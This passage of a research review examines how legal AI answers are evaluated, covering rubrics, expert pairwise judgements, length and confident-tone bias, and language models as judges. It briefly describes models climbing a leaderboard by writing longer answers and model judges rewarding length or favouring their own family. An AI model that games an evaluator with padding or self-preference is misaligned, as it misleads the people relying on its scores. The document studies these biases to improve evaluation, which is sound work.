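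Choosing the better of two answers cannot enforce this kind of standard, because one answer still wins even if both omit a controlling case. The all-or-nothing rule suits legal research, where one missed exception can reverse the advice. It would suit a persuasive brief less well, but Drozdov and colleagues used only questions with objective answers. Lawyers can apply a rubric to such questions fairly consistently. Three attorneys who checked 341 rubric items agreed about 83% of the time (0.64 after correcting for chance).

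### Using both

Several researchers have tried to turn preferences into rubrics, mostly to train general models. *OpenRubrics* (2025) gives a model pairs of answers in which people have already picked the better one, and the model writes criteria that explain the choice. The method keeps a rubric only if applying it leads to the same choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on human preferences to write a rubric for each request. These rubrics average 13 criteria, which include both rewards and penalties.

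*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria to an existing rubric. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer which mentions that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about acid. A model compares such pairs and writes new criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Training with the longer rubrics improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed ones.

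The same approach could fill some gaps in Harvey's rubrics, but it could also make a bad preference look legitimate. If lawyers chose an answer because it was longer, a model might explain the choice with a new criterion such as "analyses the issue in depth". That criterion would reproduce the lawyers' choices and pass the test in *OpenRubrics*. A lawyer should therefore check whether each new criterion describes something that matters in law.

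A rubric can also help someone compare answers. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators with legal knowledge write rubrics for Chinese legal tasks. Fixed rules or a model scored the answers, and the researchers paired answers whose scores were at least 10% apart. An annotator then checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the annotator agreed with the scores. In a blind check of 5% of these, two annotators agreed 79% of the time. That rate is well above JudgmentBench's, but the researchers had already removed the close calls and disputed pairs, where lawyers' judgement is needed most.

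In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers 75 academic fields, experts rated how fully each answer covered every rubric item. They also chose between answers, with "tie" and "both bad" among the options. The "both bad" option let them record that neither answer was good, which an ordinary win rate does not show.

There is little evidence yet on whether combining an overall preference with a checklist works better for legal answers. *SoK* reports that on four American law exams, a model that used the professor's rubric to compare scripts did no better than one that used it to score them. It found no tests in which the judge compared answers with a fixed reference and gave a reason for each criterion.

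LAiW's design would be easy to adapt for such a test. A lawyer would choose between the model's answer and the reference before scoring both, so that the rubric could not affect what she noticed. At JudgmentBench's median times, this would take about 11 minutes per pair, so an evaluator with a limited budget might ask for scores on only a sample. The most informative pairs would be those in which the lawyer preferred the lower-scoring answer. She could then say whether she had seen a strength that the rubric left out or had missed a mistake that she found when using it.

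## Do experts reward length and fluency over legal substance?

The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically took about two minutes to choose between two legal documents, which together probably ran to two or three thousand words. That is too little time to check so much legal analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. Favouring polished, confident prose could be another.

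But longer legal answers are often better. Adding a sentence about the tenant's two-month deadline to the friendly reply would make it longer and much more useful. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work deals with edge cases and details, which take up space. A judge who prefers the longer answer may be responding to its length or to its legal content, and the win rate does not show which.

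### How AlpacaEval corrected for length

Dubois and colleagues found that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. Models that learned from such preferences wrote longer answers. One training method raised the average length from 278 characters to between 496 and 683, depending on how long the training ran. When asked who made Berlin, one model credited "the German people" before training. Afterwards it wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, as the city's mayor.

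AlpacaEval, AlpacaFarm's automatic successor, at first did not control for length because people, like its automatic judge, favored longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, a model could climb it by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the fixed opponent, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50% by definition. Telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

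Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that the model wins a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + d + ℓ)).

Here m is the general difference between the model and its opponent, d adjusts for the difficulty of the question, and ℓ is the effect of length:

ℓ = φ × tanh(Δ / σ).

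Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The researchers then set ℓ to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the questions. If m + d is 0.2 and ℓ is 0.6 for one question, the model's chance of winning is 69% with its length advantage and 55% without it.

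| Model and measure | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, ordinary win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes from 0.94 to 0.98, but selectively shortening answers can still inflate the corrected win rate. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged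 from 23% to 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to make its answers.

The main difficulty with correcting for length in legal work is the assumption that length is irrelevant to quality. If a memo is longer because it covers an exception that the other memo missed, the correction can take away credit it deserves.

A regression correction for length also needs pairs in which the better answer is shorter. In JudgmentBench's original pairs, the output from the higher quality level was longer 99.3% of the time, which leaves about 11 exceptions among 1,530 comparisons. A regression would therefore have had to rely on the size of the length gap, which shows no clear relationship to the lawyers' choices. They preferred the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps, 67.1% and 70.7% in the next two quarters, and 65.7% of those with the largest. A correction based on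 these data would probably have found little effect of length, although an experiment found a large one.

### When the weaker document was longer

Yang and colleagues invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, after changing which document was longer. They left the "excellent" document alone and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new version of the weaker one, with the same instructions about quality and an added word target. If w_E is the length of the excellent document and w_B the original length of the weaker one, the target was

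T = 2w_E − w_B.

If the excellent document has 2,000 words and the weaker one has 1,000, the target is 3,000 words, so the weaker document goes from 1,000 words shorter than the excellent one to 1,000 words longer. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. They showed the lawyers the two documents in random order. Twelve lawyers made 300 judgements, each matched to the same lawyer's earlier verdict on the original pair.

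| Excellent document compared with | Judgements | Preferred excellent before | Preferred excellent after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

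p_before = 0.5 + Q + L

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is whatever else favours the excellent document. The two rates give L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points and Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points. About two thirds of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage was therefore associated with length. The 95% intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, and they don't account for several judgements coming from the same task.

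Averaged over the two rounds, the lawyers chose the longer document about 63% of the time and the excellent one 57% of the time. The 63% is close to the 62% for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, although the judges and the texts were quite different.

### Bias or extra substance?

The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changes nothing else. Either assumption could be wrong. In the 2,000-word example, the excellent document is at first twice as long as its rival, but the new rival is only one and a half times as long as the excellent document. If lawyers notice proportions more than word counts, the new rival gains less from its length than the excellent document did, and L is too low. L would also be too low if Claude padded the new version so badly that the lawyers liked it less.

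The more serious possibility is that the new version was better. A model that has to write three times as many words about an indemnification clause will probably include more legal substance. Lawyers who had no bias towards length and preferred the document with more useful analysis would choose the excellent document most of the time in the first round, and less often in the second, when its rival had gained several useful points. The results could be 70.3% and 43.7%, and the formula would still attribute 13.3 percentage points to length.

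Yang and colleagues say that the experiment cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. The experiment still weakens their main result, because it shows that the lawyers' preference for the document labelled "excellent" depended heavily on its being longer.

Haste does not seem to explain the preference. The higher-level document was almost always longer in the original study, so lawyers who relied on length to save time should have matched the intended order more often. But the quicker half of evaluations matched it 64.9% of the time and the slower half 70.8%. Some quick verdicts may have been close to random, which could hide a reliance on length. The most senior lawyers matched the intended order least often, so they must also have chosen the longer document less often than their juniors.

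A cleaner experiment would vary the length of the documents while keeping their legal content the same. A lawyer could shorten the excellent document without removing any legal points and pad the weaker one with restatements. If other lawyers then preferred the padded document, that would be strong evidence of a bias toward length.

### Can a confident tone hide errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the style of an answer affects how many mistakes people find in it. They had five language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked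 a sample themselves.

| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, while the researchers found almost the most errors there. The crowdworkers reported errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive answers, and more than half as often in cautious ones. Complex language, with long words and technical terms, did not have the same effect, since the gap between the two groups was smaller for complex language than for simple language.

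The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they could probably recognise the styles because they had designed them. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the gap for assertive answers is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, some correct and others with deliberate factual or language mistakes, and edited the results by hand. Crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, as did 20 people with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts. The table gives the Elo ratings of seven versions.

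| Version | Approximate words | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| Spelling mistakes | 100 | 1041 | 1138 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |

The Elo formula implies that the graduates would prefer a 100-word answer with one minor error to a correct 50-word answer about 65% of the time. This preference can be reasonable, since the longer answer may be more helpful despite its mistake. But the minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. An invented name does little harm in advice about stress, but in legal advice it could be the name of a case, and a wrong number could be a deadline.

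Among the 100-word answers, the graduates preferred those with bad grammar to those with several factual errors, whereas the crowdworkers rated even answers with several major errors slightly above those with bad grammar. The graduates made only 200 comparisons, so small differences between their ratings mean little. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, about as long as the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

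### What is known about lawyers

Neither experiment used lawyers or legal questions, but chatbots do make confident legal errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law, many of which depended on a change in the statute. Meta AI was wrong but highly confident in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI often applied the old rules, yet its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

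It is less clear how often such errors get past a lawyer. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking commercial legal tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a case as setting out the conditions for the defence. The reply sounds reasonable, but the cited case contains no such thing. This lawyer caught the error by opening the source, which an evaluator with two minutes per comparison is unlikely to do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that Polish examiners at first had the impression that well-written but flawed judgments were legally valid.

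Citations can make a bad answer look better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of general answers treated dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A lawyer may likewise favor a reply that cites six statutory provisions over one that cites none.

Other evidence suggests that experts do not always reward fluency or length. A confident tone had no detectable effect on which answers the contracts professors preferred, although that analysis did not measure whether the answers were right. In a trial described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM and found problems in 66% of its answers. One of the three main kinds of problem was incomplete, verbose or irrelevant output. The same tool won about three quarters of its comparisons with the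 professors, who were judging short replies to students under a word limit. People who need an answer for a case may be less patient with extra text than people who only have to pick the better answer.

### Fluency in LAiW's consultation task

Dai and colleagues made fluency one of the three criteria for consultation, so their judges were right to reward it. They think smaller legal models could acquire GPT-4's command of language through further training. But fluency could count twice, because a smooth, confident reply earns credit under the fluency criterion and may also lead the judge to overlook a legal mistake. LAiW's judges had no accuracy criterion and many of the questions were outside their field, so they were closer to Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers than to specialists.

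Length is unlikely to explain GPT-4's whole lead over the references. In JudgmentBench, the length-associated component raised the excellent documents' win rate from 57.0% to 70.3%, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. If GPT-4's and ChatGPT's replies were longer than the references and length helped them as much, removing that effect would lower GPT-4's win rate from 85% to about 76% and ChatGPT's from 79% to about 68%. This estimate is rough because the judges and texts were different, but both models would still have won comfortably.

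The effect of hidden errors is harder to estimate. GPT-4 did much worse on court reasoning, which had an accuracy criterion, than on consultation, which did not. But court reasoning probably also rewarded familiarity with court documents, so the gap doesn't show that an accuracy criterion would have lowered GPT-4's consultation score. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same legal mistake into a confident reply and a cautious one and checking whether lawyers catch it equally often.

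### Matching length and format

The simplest way to keep length from deciding a comparison is to give the model and the reference writer the same word limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests leave the expected length unclear, so stating it makes the comparison fairer. A limit also suits legal practice, where a client may want one page and a court may cap the length of a brief. The writer must then decide which points deserve the space, which is part of a lawyer's skill.

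The word limit has to suit the task, though. A limit of 100 words would be reasonable for a student's question about offers but too short for a memo on a merger. A limit also doesn't guarantee equal length. In the professors' study, the models had a word limit and longer answers still won more often. Evaluators who use existing references, such as court passages, cannot set a limit for the court, but they can ask the model for about the same number of words. Trimming finished answers to equal length is worse, because it may remove the exception or deadline that made one of them better.

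Standardising the format can stop a model from winning because it uses more lists than a human writer, but it doesn't remove a confident tone. Yang and colleagues gave Claude the same formatting instructions at all three quality levels: a descriptive title, numbered sections, tables where useful and a closing summary. They also told it to be concise, but the excellent documents were still about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The researchers could predict the lawyers' choices from features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings and list items, with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

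### Checking accuracy first

Asking judges to look for errors before they choose should lead them to give accuracy more weight. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores were more closely related to the errors when they came from people who had just marked errors than when they came from people who had not. They conclude that checking for errors influences the overall score. Part of the difference would have appeared even without that influence, because two judgments of the same answer tend to agree more when one person makes both.

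Wu and Aji had their judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the graduates' ratings imply that they would prefer a correct 100-word answer to one with a minor error about 63% of the time, up from 54% when they gave a single overall verdict. But they still rated the long answer with the error above the short correct one, by 1090 to 1040. Rating accuracy separately barely improved the crowdworkers' judgments.

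Asking a judge to rate accuracy separately directs her attention to errors, but she still needs the knowledge to find them. Her rating can also reflect her general impression of the answer. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people marked answers as less factual when the answers belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. An accuracy check of legal answers would therefore need a lawyer who knows the field, has access to the sources and has much more than two minutes.

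### Checking citations separately

Citations are the easiest part of accuracy to check without relying on the judge. Someone else can look up each case or provision before the comparison and tell the judge which ones are false. Software can do some of this checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and built a test of 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, run as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors.

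However, its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were wrong. It also averaged 15 steps per excerpt. A lawyer would have to confirm every warning before the judge saw it, or the check would count against answers with good citations. All the models that Liu and colleagues tested had trouble with subtler errors.

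*From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a missed controlling case. A reviewer can check for errors of commission against the record, but a citation check can't reveal an omission. Nothing in the text points to the missing source, so the reviewer can only find it by doing the research again.

A good reference answer makes it easier to notice when a model's answer lacks legal substance. If a lawyer's memo cites the controlling case and the model's memo doesn't, an expert who reads them side by side may notice the omission, however well the model writes. If both memos miss the case, the expert will probably choose the one that reads better.

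## Can a language model replace the expert judge?

The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent about 242 hours on comparisons and rubric scores for only 30 tasks. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. They priced the law-firm lawyers at $1,000 an hour and everyone else at $125, so roughly 21 hours of law-firm time must account for over 40% of the total. The actual cost was lower because the firms' lawyers worked pro bono, but few evaluators can count on donated time whenever a new model comes out.

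Large benchmarks need far more judgements. *PLawBench* put 850 questions to 24 models, and marking the 20,400 answers took about 300,000 decisions on single rubric items. It used a model judge for the marking, much as AlpacaFarm did for everyday requests. Using a model saves expert work, but it is worthwhile only if the model's verdicts are close enough to the experts'.

### How to validate a model judge

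A model judge's rate of agreement with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. Matching the majority of a panel of lawyers 70% of the time is a good result if a typical lawyer also matches her colleagues 70% of the time, but a poor one if she matches them 95% of the time.

Salinas and colleagues compared Llama-4 Maverick, a Meta model, with sixteen contracts professors who had judged 754 different pairs of answers. For each professor, they set aside that professor's votes, found the majority choice of the others on each pair, and calculated how often the professor and Maverick each matched it on the same pairs. About 14% of pairs dropped out for each professor because the other votes were tied or there were none. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the professor who matched it best, and more often than most of the others.

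This is encouraging, but the test is easier for a model judge than it looks. The professors preferred the AI answer in about three quarters of their comparisons between an AI and a colleague. Suppose three professors vote independently and each chooses the AI answer 75% of the time. The majority will then favour the AI answer on about 84% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the AI answer would match the majority that often without reading either answer. A fourth professor voting like the other three would match it only 67% of the time. Maverick's agreement with the majority may therefore reflect good judgment or a strong general preference for text written by AI.

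The professors' votes could help distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could check how often Maverick agreed with the majority on pairs where most professors preferred their colleague's answer, and on pairs that compared two AI systems. A preference for AI text would lead Maverick to disagree with the majority on the first set of pairs and would not help it choose on the second.

OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with a human expert about 66% of the time, slightly less often than two human experts agreed with each other (71%). Those figures cover many occupations, so they don't show how well the grader judges legal work.

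### Ranking models the professors never saw

After validating Maverick, Salinas and colleagues used it to compare eleven AI systems and the professors. They generated four answers per question from each system and had Maverick judge 42,652 pairs. At 45 seconds per comparison, the professors would have needed over 530 hours to judge the same pairs.

Maverick ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranked the professors last. It placed NotebookLM well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the human judges had. This agreement is useful evidence for Maverick as a judge, because a general preference for AI text couldn't explain the order of two AI systems.

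Surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that Google had stopped tuning its models for education. But no professor had judged the newer model's answers, so the result could also come from a bias in Maverick toward the older model's style. The researchers are more confident that AI systems beat the professors than they are in the exact order of systems with similar scores. Professors could make a hundred comparisons between the two Gemini models in about 75 minutes, which would give some indication of whether Maverick's ranking was right.

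### Choosing a judge by correlation

*PLawBench* compares three candidate judges with legal experts. Three experts graded every answer in a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each candidate's scores and the experts', where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion.

| Candidate judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
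|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

They chose Gemini, which was best only on consultation but was not weak on any task. The choice may rest on little evidence for two tasks, because 10% of the benchmark contains only six consultation questions and four drafting questions. GPT-5.1's low figure for consultation suggests that a judge validated on one kind of legal work may not be reliable on another.

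The judge's job was also fairly narrow. For consultation, it was instructed to check whether each rubric point appeared in the answer, not whether the answer was accurate. Lawyers had already decided what mattered when they wrote the rubric. A judge that chooses the better of two legal memos has to decide what matters itself, and a high correlation on rubric scoring doesn't show that it can.

### The Polish exam

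Correlation also doesn't show when a judge is far too generous, as a Polish experiment from 2025 illustrates. Lawyers who want to join Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam. In the practical part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. They need 50 points out of 100 and must avoid fundamental errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* tested three models on the exam after the human candidates had finished: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models had the same time limits as the candidates but could retrieve statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. The official examining committee marked the judgment each model wrote. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then marked the same judgments with criteria drawn from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

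| | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4o | Claude: committee | GPT-4o | Bielik: committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The rest of each total is for structure and reasoning. The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The two markers nearly agreed on the language of the better texts, so most of the difference comes from the law and the facts. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist and that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o gave both texts 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, even though it had the correct analysis to compare them with.

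Yet the Pearson correlation between the two sets of totals is about 0.80, close to the figure for *PLawBench*'s chosen judge on case analysis. Three texts are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but the example shows why an evaluator should also compare average scores. The committee and GPT-4o both ranked Bielik last, so their scores would have given the same winner in two of the three possible pairs. If the models' texts had been compared with a human candidate's judgment worth 60 points, the committee's scores would have ranked the human's text above all three. GPT-4o's scores would have done so only if the human's text had received more than 90.

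The examiners warned of "deceptive fluency" in the models' judgments, which looked professional enough to mislead an inexperienced lawyer. The researchers add that the automatic marker put too much weight on style and length. It seems to have overrated the same judgments that worried the examiners.

The experiment involved one case, three texts and one model judge that newer models have since surpassed. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because exam secrecy rules made blinding impossible, and lawyers tend to mark down work they believe is by AI. The committee members insisted that this did not affect their marks. Bias might explain a few points, but it can hardly explain a text's citations of nonexistent law. It would have helped to have GPT-4o mark some of the human candidates' judgments too. If it had given everyone about 90, its marks would be useless, while much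 higher marks for the successful candidates would have shown that it could at least recognise good work.

### Model judges in JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the lawyers' work on the same 30 tasks. For each task, they ranked the three quality levels once by the lawyers' pooled judgements and once by GPT-5.4's, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. Swapping two neighbouring levels on every task would give 0.5, so even on comparisons GPT-5.4 agreed with the lawyers slightly less than that.

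The rubric figure is weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 as a judge, because the lawyers' own rubric scores barely followed the intended order. Even an excellent judge can't reproduce a ranking that is largely noise.

The next table shows how often single judgements favoured the output from the higher quality level.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
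| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

All eight model judges in the study did better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's rubric scores matched the intended order less often than guessing would, mainly because it deducted points for faults. On average it awarded 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points to the intermediate, good and excellent outputs, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, which left almost no difference between them. Without the deductions, its average scores put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The better outputs were longer and so had more room for mistakes. GPT-5.4 may have found real faults that the lawyers missed, or it may have penalised harmless passages. A lawyer could settle this by checking a sample of the deductions.

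Claude Opus 4.8 outscored the lawyers with 89.0%, but it may have done so by favoring length, since a judge that always picked the longer output would have scored 99.3%. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings from comparisons correlated with the lawyers' at 0.611, much better than those of the larger GPT-5.4. But the researchers could also predict GPT-5.4-mini's choices from surface features such as word count and headings more accurately than they could predict the lawyers' (0.75 against 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing), while the figure for GPT-5.4 was only 0.57. The smaller model may have agreed with the lawyers partly because it shared their preference for longer documents.

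High agreement with experts is therefore not always a good sign. If experts reward length, a model judge that does the same will pass validation, and one that ignores length will look worse. The pairs in which Yang and colleagues made the weaker document longer would be a good test of this. A model judge that switched its preference to the longer document far more often than the lawyers did would be relying too much on length.

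### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between these studies comes from the length of the texts. Maverick compared answers of about 90 words on first-year contract law, a subject covered extensively in any large model's training data. GPT-5.4 had to assess long documents, often against agreements or court filings of which it was given only the ten passages most similar to the task. It couldn't tell when a memo had misread a clause outside those passages, whereas the lawyers could open the full files.

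How well a model can replace the expert also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. The professors judged most AI answers better than the professors' three-minute replies, so many pairs were easy to judge. JudgmentBench's outputs, by contrast, all came from one model working from the same materials. GPT-5.4's pooled comparisons ranked "good" above "intermediate" on 26 of the 30 tasks, but "excellent" above "good" on only 17, compared with 28 and 25 for the lawyers. As legal models improve, more comparisons will be between two strong answers, where GPT-5.4 did badly.

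Pooling verdicts also makes a model judge better at ranking systems than at judging single pairs, but it helps less than it does with a panel of lawyers. Seventeen lawyers each have their own preferences, while seventeen verdicts from GPT-5.4 all reflect the same ones. If GPT-5.4 is biased against cautious answers, that bias will affect its verdicts on every question. A model judge therefore counts as a single judge when results are generalised to other judges, however many comparisons it makes.

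### Position and family

Even when both answers are good, a model judge can show position bias, a tendency to favour the first or second answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the evaluator always puts the tested model's answer first, that model will win 60% of the comparisons instead of 50%. Shuffling the order brings the expected rate back to 50%, but position still adds noise to individual verdicts. Showing every pair in both orders, as in the 2025 study of circular preferences, removes the bias more completely but requires twice as many judgements.

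The other bias is a preference for answers from the judge's own model family. Salinas and colleagues list both biases as known weaknesses of model judges but did not measure either. They did avoid the most obvious form of family preference, because their judge was a Meta model and none of the systems they ranked was from Meta.

The risk of bias was greater in *PLawBench*, because its judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models being tested. It gave its own answers an overall score of 66.35%, behind GPT-5.2 (69.67%), GPT-5 (67.76%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (66.47%). Any bias towards its own answers was too small to put Gemini first, but even a slight bias could have placed it above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored less than half a point lower.

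The Polish marks show no preference for a judge's own model family, since GPT-4o gave Claude's judgment two points more than GPT-4.1's. JudgmentBench can't test for this preference because Claude wrote every output, so a bias towards Claude would not favour either answer in a pair. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 may have easily recognised what another Claude model does when told to be excellent.

An evaluator needs expert verdicts on answers from several families to measure family preference, because a Gemini judge might prefer Gemini's answers because they are better. If the judge scores Gemini's answers five points higher than the experts do but matches the experts' scores for every other family, the five points are probably bias.

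### Correcting a model judge with expert verdicts

An evaluator can combine a few expert verdicts with many from a model. Experts can judge a random sample of the comparisons, and the evaluator can use that sample to estimate the model judge's average error and correct for it.

Suppose a model judge compares a legal model's answers with lawyers' answers to 1,000 questions and prefers the legal model's answer 70% of the time. Lawyers then judge a random 100 of these pairs, with the following results.

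| | Judge prefers the model's answer | Judge prefers the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer prefers the model's answer | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Lawyer prefers the reference | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

On these 100 pairs, the judge gave the legal model a win rate of 72% and the lawyers gave it 60%, so the judge was 12 points too generous. The corrected win rate for all 1,000 questions is

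70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%.

After the correction, the model judge adds only a little precision in this case. The lawyers' 100 verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 4.9 points. The judge agreed with the lawyers 80% of the time, and adding its 1,000 verdicts reduces the standard error to about 4.4 points, equivalent to having 125 lawyers' verdicts instead of 100. With 95% agreement, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points, equivalent to roughly 350 lawyers' verdicts. With 66% agreement, the figure for GDPval's grader, it would rise to about 5.6 points if the judge were still 12 points too generous, and the evaluator would do better to use the lawyers' verdicts alone. A more refined version of the correction gives the judge less weight when agreement is low, which avoids this loss of precision but saves little expert time.

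The judge's win rate for each legal model needs its own correction. Suppose the judge gives model A 70% and model B 65%, but overstates A's rate by 12 points and B's by only 3. The corrected rates are 58% and 62%, so B is ahead. Applying A's correction to both would have left A ahead. The professors' votes on Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't correct Maverick's verdicts on Claude Opus 4.7, which no professor has judged.

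The sample must also be random. If lawyers see only short answers, or only pairs on which the model judge was confident, their verdicts won't reveal its errors on the rest. The corrected win rate also depends on which experts judged the sample. If all 100 verdicts came from someone as strict as LAiW's judge B, the corrected win rate would reflect that strictness, and the standard error of 4.4 points would not include the uncertainty from the choice of expert. Dividing the 100 pairs among many lawyers would reduce that risk.
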